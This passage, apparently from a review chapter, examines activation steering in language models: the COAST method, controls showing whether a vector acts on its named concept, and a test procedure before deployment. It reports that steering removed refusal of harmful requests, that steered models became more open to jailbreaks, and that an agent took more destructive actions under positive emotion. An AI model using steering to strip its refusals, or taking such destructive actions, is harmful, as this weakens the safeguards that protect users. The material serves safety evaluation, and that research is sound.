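### Choosing a less disruptive activation

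Removing the refusal component protects only one direction. A broader remedy looks for a change that moves the activation just as far towards the target but disturbs less elsewhere. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method, called COAST. Many activations have the same cosine similarity to a steering direction, so COAST can choose one that causes less disturbance.

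COAST works as follows:

1. Rescale the activation $h$ and the steering direction $d$ to length 1.
2. Choose an alignment budget, the cosine similarity that the steered activation should have with $d$.
3. Run the model on ordinary text and estimate which changes to its activations are likely to be costly.
4. Rotate $h$ straight towards $d$ until it meets the budget.
5. From there, move in small steps among the activations that meet the budget, each time in the direction that reduces the estimated damage fastest.
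6. Restore the activation's original length.

For a candidate activation $x$, the estimated damage is

$$J(x) = (x-h)^{\top}\,\Sigma\,(x-h), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}\left[a a^{\top}\right]$$

where $a$ runs over activations on ordinary text. The matrix $\Sigma$ makes a change expensive if it lies along a direction in which the model's activations are usually large. It also takes account of numbers that tend to rise and fall together.

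Suppose activations have three numbers, $d$ is (1, 0, 0) and $h$ is (0, 0.6, 0.8). Changing the third number does nine times as much damage as changing either of the others by the same amount, and the alignment budget is 0.6. Rotating straight towards $d$ gives (0.6, 0.48, 0.64), which changes the third number by 0.16. COAST would give approximately (0.6, 0.32, 0.73). This changes the second number more but the third by only 0.07, and it halves the damage outside the target direction from about 0.24 to 0.12. If equal changes to each number did equal damage, the straight rotation would be the best choice.

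Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST on four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and measured accuracy on six small benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. At the same level of steering success, accuracy was up to 20 points higher with COAST than with ordinary vector addition. Steered models generated text 0.9% to 4% more slowly than unsteered ones. The method also needs an estimate of $\Sigma$, which has nearly 17 million entries for a layer with 4,096 numbers per token.

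Most of the benefit seems to come from preserving the activation's length, which the straight rotation also does. The table compares the two methods' results, averaged over a range of steering strengths.

| Model | Steering success, rotation | Steering success, COAST | Accuracy, rotation | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
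| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |

The differences are small and don't all favour COAST. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that its steps were sometimes too large to find the best activation, and they say finer tuning could fix this. Their proof that the method reaches the least damaging activation applies to continuous movement, not to a limited number of steps.

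They also report that, across different steering strengths on Qwen2.5-14B, the correlation between estimated damage and accuracy was below −0.9 on every benchmark. Stronger steering usually moves activations farther and lowers accuracy, so the plain distance from $h$ to $x$ might predict the losses almost as well. Comparing the two measures at a fixed strength would show whether the weighting improves the prediction.

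For safety, the larger problem is the choice of target. In these experiments, "steering success" means the model complied with a harmful request. COAST therefore preserved general abilities while the steering removed refusal. The main results don't show whether COAST would protect refusal when the steering targets something else, such as politeness or honesty.

The standard weighting might protect refusal too little. Ordinary text contains few dangerous requests, so activations may rarely be large along the directions that matter for refusing them, and $\Sigma$ would then give little weight to changes along those directions. Nguyen and colleagues allow for this by letting an operator give chosen features extra weight. An operator could protect the refusal direction this way, but Li and colleagues' results suggest that the protection would be partial, since most of the change in harmful compliance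 remained after they removed the overlap entirely.

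## Showing that the intended concept caused the effect

A steering vector can raise the score for a behaviour without acting on the concept in its name. For example, a vector built against sycophancy should make a model rely on the facts when a user is mistaken. But the score would also rise if the vector disrupted the model enough to weaken its learned tendencies in general, made the word "No" more likely, or made the model contradict every user. These vectors would behave very differently in use, so a safety team needs to know which kind it has.

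### Other explanations for a higher score

General disruption is easiest to see when steering in opposite directions has the same effect. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) built CAA vectors for seven behaviours in four instruction-tuned models. On multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, the hallucination vectors moved answers the intended way in seven of eight tests. But in free text, a judge model rated hallucination at 1.86 out of 4 without steering, and at about 2.08 with steering either towards or away from it. The increase is small, but because it occurred in both directions, it looks more like general disruption than control over hallucination.

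The examples used to build a vector can also contain a shortcut. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built CAA vectors from questions about whether an action is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting, with (A) always meaning taboo, (B) normal and (C) expected. They then changed which letter stood for which judgement while keeping the vectors fixed. A vector that steers towards "expected" should favour whichever letter now marks that answer.

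Averaged over four models, the effect mostly followed the old letters. With the original lettering, steering widened the gap between the wanted and unwanted answers by 4.63. Under five new letterings, the gap between the old letters still widened by 3.00 to 4.13, while the gap between the intended judgements changed by between −0.97 and 2.18. The letter effect almost vanished when the team recorded the activations before the answer options appeared. Vectors built from a dataset of everyday moral judgements, however, followed the meaning more than the letter. Shuffling the letters while building a vector, as Tan and colleagues did, is meant to prevent the vector from following the letters.

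A vector may also amplify whichever answer the model already prefers. Models often prefer the correct answer, so the difference between correct and incorrect answers is partly a difference between likely and unlikely ones. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma-3-4B with questions about social bias and safety. One fixed vector, built to favour correct answers, favoured whichever answer the model already leaned towards, even when that answer was wrong. Such a vector could raise the average score while making the model worse on the questions it already tends to get wrong.

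### Matching directions by how much they disturb the model

To rule out general disruption as the cause of an effect, researchers compare a steering vector with random or scrambled vectors of matched strength, which usually means equal length. But later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others, so two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. A steering vector might therefore outperform random ones only because it disturbs the outputs more.

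Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, instead match how far each direction shifts the model's outputs on neutral prompts. They measure the shift with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. If the unsteered model gives token $t$ the probability $p(t)$ and the steered model gives it $q(t)$, the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

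The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. For example, if only two tokens are possible, each with a probability of 50% without steering, and steering changes these probabilities to 71% and 29%, the divergence is about 0.10.

The team adjusted the strength of every direction until its average divergence was between 0.09 and 0.11. The neutral prompts were separate from the sycophancy questions, so nobody could tune a direction's strength to improve its sycophancy score. For small changes, the divergence is roughly

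$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c^2 s$$

where $c$ is the steering strength and $s$ is how sensitive the outputs are to that direction. If $s$ is 8 for one unit vector and 2 for another, they reach a divergence of 0.1 at strengths of about 0.16 and 0.32. At equal strength, the first would cause four times as much divergence as the second.

Once the divergence is equal, differences in the sycophancy score depend mainly on where the directions point. However, the match holds only for the prompts, model and 16 output tokens on which the team measured it. Two directions that disturb neutral text equally could still disturb conversations with opinionated users by different amounts.

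### The anti-sycophancy audit

Luo and colleagues compared a CAA vector with 960 other directions, 320 from each of three families:

- **Random directions** can point anywhere in activation space. They test whether any disturbance of the same size would produce the effect.
- **Subspace directions** are random mixtures of the eight directions along which the activations vary most. They test whether a push along these main axes is enough.
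- **Sign-flipped directions** come from the same contrast differences as the steering vector, but the team reversed each difference with a probability of one half before averaging. This keeps the texts and the method while scrambling which answers count as wanted.

The audit steered Qwen3-14B at layer 28 on 128 sycophancy questions and measured the gap between the model's raw scores for the two answers to each question. Steering with the CAA vector moved this gap by an average of 4.23 towards the answer that doesn't defer to the user.

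| Comparison family | Effect that 95% of directions stayed below | Directions that beat the CAA vector | Adjusted p-value | Share with cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the CAA vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0% |
| Subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 7.8% |
| Sign-flipped | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 25.3% |

By the threshold of 0.01 that the team had set in advance, the vector beat the first two families but not the sign-flipped one. It failed narrowly, since given the other two results, it would have passed if only two sign-flipped directions had beaten it.

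Random directions raised the gap by 1.12 on average, which is 26.5% of the CAA vector's effect of 4.23. A random direction is as likely as its opposite, so this average would be close to zero if reversing a direction always reversed its effect. Some of the rise must therefore come from disturbance that raises the gap whichever way the direction points. Such disturbance seems to explain little of the CAA vector's effect, because reversing the vector moved the gap by −3.90. Averaging the two effects leaves a rise of only about 0.17 that is common to both directions.

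In Raj's experiments, random directions had average effects close to zero, even when matched by divergence. Raj averaged over steering towards and away from each behaviour, so if the behaviour increased in both cases, it would count once as a success and once as a failure. This may explain why Raj's result differs from Luo and colleagues'.

Effects also vary among random directions, so a single one is a weak control. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) used only one random direction in its steering experiment, and steering along it lowered the study's "social" measure by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two of the strengths tested.

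Luo and colleagues set a second requirement for the questions that steering affected worst. They compared the seventh-lowest of the 128 changes, −1.50, with the same figure for the other directions. The CAA vector failed this test against all three families.

### Why the sign-flipped directions overlap with the vector

All four directions that beat the CAA vector had cosine similarities of at least 0.80 to it. Flipping the signs of some contrast differences can leave their average pointing in a similar direction. For example, the differences (3, 1), (2, 2) and (4, 0) average to (3, 1). Flipping only the first gives an average of (1, 0.33), which points in the same direction. Flipping only the second gives an average with a cosine similarity of 0.87 to the original, and flipping only the third gives 0.60. Flipping two or all three gives the same directions in reverse.

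Flipping labels shortens the average difference vector, because the differences partly cancel. In many tests of this kind, that loss of length would be evidence that the original labels matter. Matching by divergence discards this evidence, because it strengthens each flipped vector until it disturbs the outputs as much as the original vector does.

The typical spread of the similarities is approximately

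$$A = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (d_i \cdot u)^2}{\sum_i \|d_i\|^2}}$$

where $d_i$ is a contrast difference and $u$ is the steering vector scaled to length 1. For the audited vector, $A$ was 0.61 and the measured spread was 0.58. Adding more examples does not automatically reduce it.

$A$ is closely related to directional agreement. If all the differences have the same length, $A$ is the root mean square of the cosine similarities that directional agreement averages. Consistent contrasts therefore make the sign-flipped comparison harder to pass. If every contrast difference were identical, about half the flipped directions would match the steering vector exactly, so no steering vector could outperform them. The spread ranged from 0.44 to 0.92 across 21 combinations of dataset, model and layer, all using models from two related Qwen series.

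The test is still valid despite this overlap. If it made no difference which answer in each pair counted as wanted, the real labelling would be one of many equally likely sign patterns, and it would rank in the top 1% about 1% of the time, however similar the directions were. But many of the flipped directions still contain much of the original vector, so a vector that fails to beat them could still contain the intended concept.

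Raj also found shuffled labels to be the hardest comparison in three of four models. The CAA vector beat the 97.5th percentile of the shuffled directions in 72.5% of the 109 combinations of model, behaviour and strength. That percentile is a rough estimate because each combination had only 20 shuffled directions.

Comparing a steering vector with random directions is also a limited test, because nearly all random directions are almost perpendicular to it. Luo and colleagues grouped all 960 directions by their similarity to the CAA vector and found that fairly dissimilar directions also worked well.

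| Average cosine similarity to the CAA vector | Share of the CAA vector's effect |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

The vector therefore outperforms unrelated directions, but many other directions also reduce measured sycophancy. The team ran this analysis after seeing the audit's results, and it covers only one behaviour at one layer of one model.

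Even if the vector beat the sign-flipped family, its effect could still be an artefact of how the answers began. In every example used to build the vector, the wanted answer began with "No" and the unwanted one with "Yes". If the test questions followed the same pattern, a vector that merely favoured "No" could beat all three families.

### New questions and users who are right

The team next built vectors from a new set of factual claims and tested them on 1,024 other claims, using Qwen3-14B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Gemma-3-27B. The improvement in accuracy did not carry over to the new claims in any of the three models. In Qwen, steering moved the gap towards the wanted answer by an average of 0.37, but a model whose gap moves from −3 to −2.63, for example, still picks the wrong answer. DeepSeek showed no reliable improvement in either accuracy or the gap, and in Gemma the gap moved slightly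 the wrong way.

Sycophancy tests often feature users who are wrong, so a model that contradicted everyone would do very well on them. To check for this, Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 science facts, one from a user who has the fact wrong and one from a user who has it right. They scored Qwen and DeepSeek in two ways, by each model's preference between complete answer choices and by its preference between written continuations.

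In all four tests, the score rose when the user was wrong, which is the result a typical study would report. In three of the four, the score fell when the user was right. The exception was Qwen's preference between answer choices, but accuracy did not improve there either. Accuracy fell from 79.7% to 78.1% with wrong users and stayed at 98.4% with right ones.

The three mixed results are consistent with a general tendency to oppose the user, as Luo and colleagues note, but also with a model that gives the user's opinion less weight, which is what an anti-sycophancy vector is supposed to do. Suppose a model's own knowledge favours the right answer by 1, and the user's opinion adds 2 when the user is right and subtracts 2 when the user is wrong. The right answer's margin is then 3 when the user is right and −1 when the user is wrong. Halving the weight of the opinion changes these margins to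 2 and 0, so the margin falls when the user is right even though the model has no tendency to oppose the user.

If the vector made the model contrary, the weight on the user's opinion would become negative, and the model would answer more accurately when the user was wrong than when the user was right. Asking the same questions without a user opinion would help tell these cases apart. The vector would not have improved the model's knowledge of the facts in either case.

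### Human raters and the automatic judge

Three people then rated short free-text answers about the same 64 facts. Steering DeepSeek raised the share of answers that gave the correct fact by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong, with no sign of a loss when the user was right. Steering Qwen raised the share by only 1.6 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The human ratings supported factual correction in DeepSeek but not in Qwen, although only Qwen had passed a mirrored test with users who were right and users who were wrong.

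The raters agreed almost perfectly. But nearly all the answers reached the 64-token limit, so the result may not hold for longer answers.

Luo and colleagues had planned to have an automatic judge, Gemma-3-27B, label the much larger set of answers produced with the comparison directions. Its F1 score against the human ratings was 0.56, below the 0.80 they had required, so they treated its 246,528 labels as exploratory. They therefore have no confirmed test of whether the CAA vector corrects facts in free text better than the comparison directions do. Automatic judges can work well on other tasks. Gao and colleagues' panel of three judges correlated at 0.93 with human scores on 180 answers about hallucination, refusal and sycophancy.

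### Positive controls and failed tests

Luo and colleagues checked whether real effects could pass this demanding test, using one vector that makes a model continue English text in French and another that makes its language less toxic. They used 512 test items for each vector and 999 directions per family. The French vector passed the full test in both Qwen and DeepSeek, including the requirement for the worst-affected items. The detoxification vector passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen.

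These three passes are fragile. The sign-flipped comparison assumes that if the concept played no role, either orientation of each contrast pair would be equally likely. The team tested small departures from this assumption, using a sensitivity parameter of 1.10. By the usual definition, this allows odds of up to 1.1 to 1, or about 52% against 48%. In the worst case within that limit, none of the passes would hold.

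Luo and colleagues also stress that a failed test does not prove there is no effect. A vector has to beat all three families on both the average and the worst-affected questions, so one insensitive part of the test is enough to make it fail. To check how sensitive the average is, they constructed directions with known cosine similarities to the gradient of the sycophancy score, the direction that raises the score fastest.

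The real CAA vector had a similarity of 0.15 to this gradient. Constructed directions with the same similarity moved the gap by 3.94 on average, but they did not reliably beat all three families, even under a more lenient threshold than the audit's. So the audit could easily miss an effect almost as large as the one it measured. The team did not run this check on the worst-affected questions, so we don't know how large an improvement would have to be for that component to detect it.

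### Causing a behaviour and representing a concept

Even if a vector passes every comparison, this shows only that moving activations along it causes the behaviour. The unsteered model may represent the concept in some other way. Work on activation patching, which replaces part of a model's activation on one input with its value on another, shows how this can happen. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching can activate a dormant pathway, which could affect the output but normally doesn't.

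Their toy example is a network that copies its input. For input $x$, its three internal numbers are $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is

$$0 \times \text{first} + 2 \times \text{second} + 1 \times \text{third}$$

In normal use, the output depends only on the third number. The first has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always zero. For input 1, the activation is (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. Replacing the activation's component along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the component it would have for input 5 changes the activation to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 5. The network behaves as if its input had changed to 5, but the effect came through the second number, which it does not normally use.

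Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and report cases of it in a real language model, on name-tracking and fact-recall tasks. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that the proposed check compares a direction's effect with the effect of only the part that later computation can use. In the toy network, this check would classify even the third number as an illusion, because the restricted patch outputs 1.8 instead of 5. They also consider the evidence from real models weak, because the disputed directions in the name-tracking task produced the intended answer at most 4.2% of the time.

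Wu and colleagues don't dispute that the toy intervention changes the output, but they regard such cases as discoveries about how networks spread information across many numbers. The problem may also be less common in steering, because most steering vectors are added to the residual stream, and Makelov and colleagues argue that interventions there are less prone to it. However, a strong steering vector can push activations to values that no ordinary text produces.

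Behaviour may also fail to identify a direction because several vectors can have the same effect. If later layers ignore some direction, adding any amount of it to a steering vector leaves the outputs unchanged. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) proves this for changes small enough that the outputs respond approximately linearly. Venkatesh and Kurapath also added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in two models, and the trait scores barely changed.

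Another of their results is harder to interpret. Two sentiment vectors for Llama-3.1-8B, built by different methods, gave similar sentiment scores despite a cosine similarity of −0.54. In Luo and colleagues' audit, by contrast, directions with a similarity of about −0.49 to the CAA vector lowered the score that the CAA vector raised. Even nearly opposite vectors would give similar scores if neither had much effect, so the sentiment comparison is informative only if both vectors clearly changed the model's sentiment.

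Comparing a steering direction with one for a related concept gives stronger evidence than comparing it with random directions alone. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) requires that steering towards Paris make Paris more likely relative to Tokyo, that steering towards Tokyo do the reverse, and that random directions do neither. Passing this test would rule out a general disturbance as the cause of the effect, though several different vectors for Paris might still pass.

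Angles between steering vectors describe a model's own values only if the vectors follow the directions that the model uses. Output-optimised vectors may not follow those directions. They raised their target values, but their arrangement did not resemble Schwartz's circle.

The angles between contrast-based vectors give some information about spillover. Among Raj's seven behaviours, the cosine similarity between two vectors had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with the effect that steering one behaviour had on the other. This is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0002 in a permutation test). But when Raj ignored the signs and compared only the sizes of the similarities and effects, the correlation was 0.04.

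## What to test before relying on a steered model

An operator who knows the angles between steering vectors and that the intended concept caused the effect still has to test whether the steered model is good enough for a particular job. The procedure below combines the necessary tests, most of which researchers have developed separately. Its order and stopping rules are a synthesis of that work, not an established standard.

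| Step | Failure it catches | Result that should stop use |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim and the setting | Success on a test that doesn't resemble the real use | Nobody can name a result that would refute the claim |
| 2. Fix the layer and strength on separate data | Settings that suit the test questions by luck | The effect mostly disappears on new questions |
| 3. Test the target in free text | Vectors that only move multiple-choice answers or spoil the writing | No gain in free text, or coherence below a preset floor |
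| 4. Measure other values, abilities and safety behaviours | Spillover | The data can't exclude a loss larger than the operator's limit |
| 5. Change the prompts and lengthen the conversations | Losses that ordinary short prompts don't reveal | Safety falls past its limit under attack, or quality decays over the turns |
| 6. Compare with prompting and fine-tuning | Needless damage from steering | A simpler method does the same job with less harm |
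| 7. Monitor after release | Problems from users, attacks and updates that nobody tested | Live results leave the range measured before release |

### A claim that a test could refute

A claim about steering should be specific enough to test, unlike "this vector makes the model honest." A better claim would be that in English support chats of up to 20 turns, steering raises the share of answers admitting a known mistake from 60% to at least 75%, while harmful compliance rises by no more than one percentage point. The claim should also specify the model version, the tools the model can use, who writes the system prompt and the sampling method.

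Whether steering seems to work can depend on how output tokens are selected. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards short-term thinking and asked whether it would take a car now or wait a year for a better one. Its answer was to wait, so the vector seemed to have failed. But "latter", which began that answer, and "immediate" each had a next-token probability of 0.39. With random sampling, the model would have given the impatient answer about as often as the patient one.

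Test results are often ambiguous, so it helps to set two thresholds in advance. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* sets two for a group of virology tasks. A score below 50% rules out the capability of concern, a score above 80% is evidence that the model has it, and anything in between requires more evaluation. A steering test could likewise have one range of scores for using the steered model, one for not using it, and one for collecting more data.

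The operator should then choose the layer and strength using questions that are not in the final test. Suppose a vector has no real effect, and each measured gain has a standard error of 3 percentage points. The best of 20 independent combinations of layer and strength would still appear to gain about 5.6 points on average by luck, and its average gain on new questions would be zero.

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) used separate data for each stage: 256 examples to build each vector, another 100 to choose among five strengths, and new material for the tests. The vectors were meant to stop models refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé picked the strength with the largest gap between the share of harmless requests the model answered and the share of harmful ones it answered, so a vector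 that made the model answer everything would have scored badly.

### Free text and coherence

In a study by Pres and colleagues, a corrigibility vector worked on multiple-choice questions but failed on one of them when the choices were removed. The question asked Llama 2 to authorise a more formal tone. The steered model picked "Yes, I authorize this change" from two listed answers, but without the list it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation.

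The team also wrote down how steering changed the probability of prewritten answers to 50 open-ended prompts. Some answers showed the behaviour and others showed its opposite. A good vector should make answers showing the behaviour more likely and the opposite answers less likely, but the myopia vector made both less likely. This measure detects changes that a single sampled answer would miss, but GPT-4 wrote the answers, so Llama 2 might never have produced them itself.

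A free-text test needs to measure writing quality as well as the target behavior. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering could undo system prompts that told Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B to be dishonest or dismissive. In the honesty test, the system prompt described a specific mistake the model had made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asked about it. A judge model could therefore compare each answer with the known truth and count omissions as dishonesty.

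Herbster and colleagues chose the settings with the highest trait scores among those that kept at least 90% of the coherence of a well-behaved, unsteered model. On Llama, honesty reached about 62 to 77 out of 100, depending on the method, with coherence at 87 to 89. These are the best scores from a search over layers and steering strengths, so they may be a little too high. The later tests on long conversations and other benchmarks are better evidence because they used new material.

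Coherence here means fluency, structure and grammar, and a fluent answer can be wrong. The team therefore also tested knowledge, conversation and instruction following, and found that three ways of applying much the same direction had different costs. Two of them depend on the activation's projection $\rho$ onto the honesty direction:

- Fixed steering adds the same amount to every token.
- Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) leaves a token alone if $\rho$ is above a boundary $m$. Otherwise it moves the projection to a fixed target.
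- Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) uses the same boundary but adds $2\alpha(m-\rho)$, so at $\alpha = 1$ it reflects the projection across the boundary.

With a boundary of 2 and a target of 5, StTP moves projections of 1.8 and −3 both to 5. StMP moves them to 2.2 and 7, so the token just below the boundary hardly changes. This difference mattered on Llama, where tokens from ordinary questions often lay near or below the honesty boundary. StTP steered many of them and reduced the model's general abilities, while StMP preserved those abilities best. Fixed steering lowered scores on all three capability benchmarks. An operator using a gate like this should check how often it activates on ordinary text.

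The judge needs checking too. The critique *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that evaluators from the same model family as the tested model may agree because they share assumptions. A judge from another family and a sample of human ratings would help detect shared assumptions.

### Which other behaviours to measure

Goyal and Daumé distinguish three kinds of specificity. General specificity means that steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that it preserves behaviours closely related to the target, and robust specificity means that it still preserves them when conditions change, such as during an attack. For a vector meant to reduce needless refusals, the related behaviour is refusing harmful requests.

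Value geometry is useful for choosing additional tests. If Schwartz's circle places dependability opposite the steered value, or the model's own directions for two values are unusually close, the panel should include those values. But geometry shouldn't be a reason to drop tests. Forecasts of side effects missed most of the largest ones, and refusal isn't on the circle, so the panel should always include a fixed set of safety tests.

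If the model can use tools, the panel also has to cover its actions. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that positive emotions reduced the model's deliberation and increased destructive actions. A cheerfulness vector could therefore do well in conversational tests and still make an agent more likely to delete files without checking.

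### Refusals that look like values

A value score can rise because the model refuses more requests, even if its values haven't changed. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* examined a test with 43,960 requests, each an implicit choice between two of 265 values. A judge scored every answer from 0 (strongly opposed to the value) to 6 (strongly in favour). For some values, such as intellectual property rights, the example answers that defined a score of 6 were mostly refusals. Many leading models' value rankings correlated strongly with the share of refusals among each value's score-6 examples. The correlation was positive for Claude models and negative for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

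Suppose answers are scored on how strongly they express a value, and a refusal scores 6 while the model's other answers average 3. If the model refuses 10 of 100 requests, its average is 3.3. If steering raises refusals to 40, the average rises to 4.2, even though the other answers still average 3.

The simplest precaution is to report refusals separately and compare value scores only on requests that both the steered and the unsteered model answer. But this leaves out many of the requests where safety matters most. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* instead rebuilt the test with requests and sample answers chosen to avoid refusals. Changes in value scores after training were then less correlated with the original refusal measure, though still correlated. Values associated with caution seem to rise and fall together even when the model refuses nothing. A vector that raises scores for privacy,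 child safety and sensitivity to trauma at once may therefore have made the model more cautious in general, and testing only one of those values wouldn't reveal this.

### Averages that hide serious harm

If steering raises the compassion score by 5 points in 95 conversations and lowers it by 60 in the other five, the average still rises by 1.75 points. If the users in those five conversations were in crisis, steering has made the model less compassionate toward the people who most needed compassion.

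Averaging across different tests can hide harm in the same way. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) rescales eleven measures of side effects and averages them with equal weight. Under that formula, a method that lowered jailbreak resistance by 55% of the range and changed nothing else would get a composite score of only 0.05. The paper also reports each measure separately, and those results matter more for a safety decision. An operator should set a limit for each protected behaviour and report the average alongside the number of severe failures and the worst result for any important group of users or requests.

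### Why "not significant" doesn't mean safe

A standard significance test checks whether the data could plausibly have arisen if steering changed nothing. If so, steering may have had no effect, or it may have had a large effect that the sample was too small to detect. On Llama-3.1-8B, one of Goyal and Daumé's vectors lowered accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU from 55% to 48%. They describe general abilities as largely maintained, partly because drops like this were not statistically significant. An operator who cares about a 7-point loss can't treat the lack of significance as evidence of safety.

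To show that a change is small enough, the operator first has to decide how large a loss would be acceptable. This limit is called the margin. Harmful compliance is a problem only if it rises, so the relevant test is one of non-inferiority, which checks whether the data rule out a rise larger than the margin. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the rates of harmful answers without and with steering, and each version of the model answers $n$ separate requests, an approximate 95% upper bound on the rise is

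$$U = (p_1-p_0) + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}{n}}$$

The vector passes if $U$ is below the margin. Here are two invented results with a margin of 3 percentage points.

| Requests per version | Unsteered rate | Steered rate | Standard p-value | Upper bound on the rise | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2% | 4% | 0.24 | 4.8 points | Not shown |
| 2,000 | 2% | 3% | 0.04 | 1.8 points | Yes |

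The small test found no significant change but couldn't exclude a rise of 4.8 points. The large test found a significant rise, but probably of no more than 1.8 points. Anyone who approved vectors for having "no significant harm" would approve based on the small test and reject based on the large one, and could make approval easier by running smaller tests.

An operator might not want some behaviours, such as a model's political views, to change in either direction. An equivalence test then requires the data to rule out both a rise and a fall larger than the margin. The whole 90% confidence interval must lie between the two limits, which is equivalent to passing two one-sided tests at the 5% level.

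Luo and colleagues tested an anti-sycophancy vector with a margin of 10 points, meaning that steering could not lower the share of correct answers by more than that when the user was already right. In human ratings of DeepSeek, the share rose by 3.1 points, with a 99% lower bound of −6.3, so the vector passed. It would have failed with a margin of 5 points. The operator therefore has to set the margin before seeing the results, based on how much harm is acceptable in the intended use.

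If a steering vector must pass a test for every protected behaviour, adding tests doesn't make a harmful vector easier to approve, but it does make a harmless one more likely to fail. If a harmless vector has a 90% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it will pass all 20 only about 12% of the time. Testing many behaviours therefore requires large samples, so that each test rarely rejects a harmless vector.

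### Attacks, new languages and long conversations

In Goyal and Daumé's study, the vectors reduced safety most under jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. They put 25 jailbreak prompts in front of each of 100 harmful requests. The table shows the results for vectors built from the average difference between activations, as in CAA. A safety score of 1 means the automatic classifier judged no answer harmful.

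| Model | Harmless requests answered, before → after | Safety on plain harmful requests, before → after | Safety under jailbreaks, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

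All five methods in the study lowered safety scores under jailbreaks in all four models, by 0.05 to 0.30, even though the training examples included harmful requests paired with refusals. One method also removed the part of the steering direction that lay along the refusal direction, but it still lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 0.25.

Goyal and Daumé suggest a reason based on a two-dimensional map of Qwen's activations, where harmful requests with jailbreak prompts lay close to harmless requests. A vector that makes the model answer harmless-looking requests may therefore also make it answer disguised harmful ones. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the map shows only two dimensions at one layer. They found a similar weakness in vectors that make a model rely on a supplied document over its own knowledge. Models steered this way were also more easily misled by irrelevant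 documents.

An operator could use jailbreaks when choosing the steering strength, but Goyal and Daumé warn that the resulting settings may not withstand new attacks. The operator should therefore keep some kinds of attack out of the tuning data and use them only in the final test.

Changing the language is a milder test, and it produced a different pattern of results. Yang and colleagues built interventions from English examples and tested them on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the target concept, and separately for how relevant it was to the request. Some results for Gemma-2-2B follow, each relative to the unsteered model in the same language.

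| Method | Gain in concept, English | Gain in concept, other languages | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| A-PSR (learned steering, strength varies by token) | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| HyperSteer (a network writes the vector from a description) | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
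| Average difference | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

In the new languages, the average-difference method produced the same gain in the target concept but more than twice the loss of relevance. A team that tested only for the target concept would have concluded that the vector transferred perfectly.

Longer conversations can expose further problems. Herbster and colleagues simulated conversations by having an unsteered copy of the model play the user. They ran 20 five-turn honesty scenarios and 40 ten-turn conversations in which the simulated user was distressed and looking for support. To measure repetition, they counted how many of the assistant's sentences closely resembled earlier ones and how many of its four-word sequences had already appeared. Unsteered models also repeat themselves more as conversations lengthen, so the right baseline is the unsteered model's counts.

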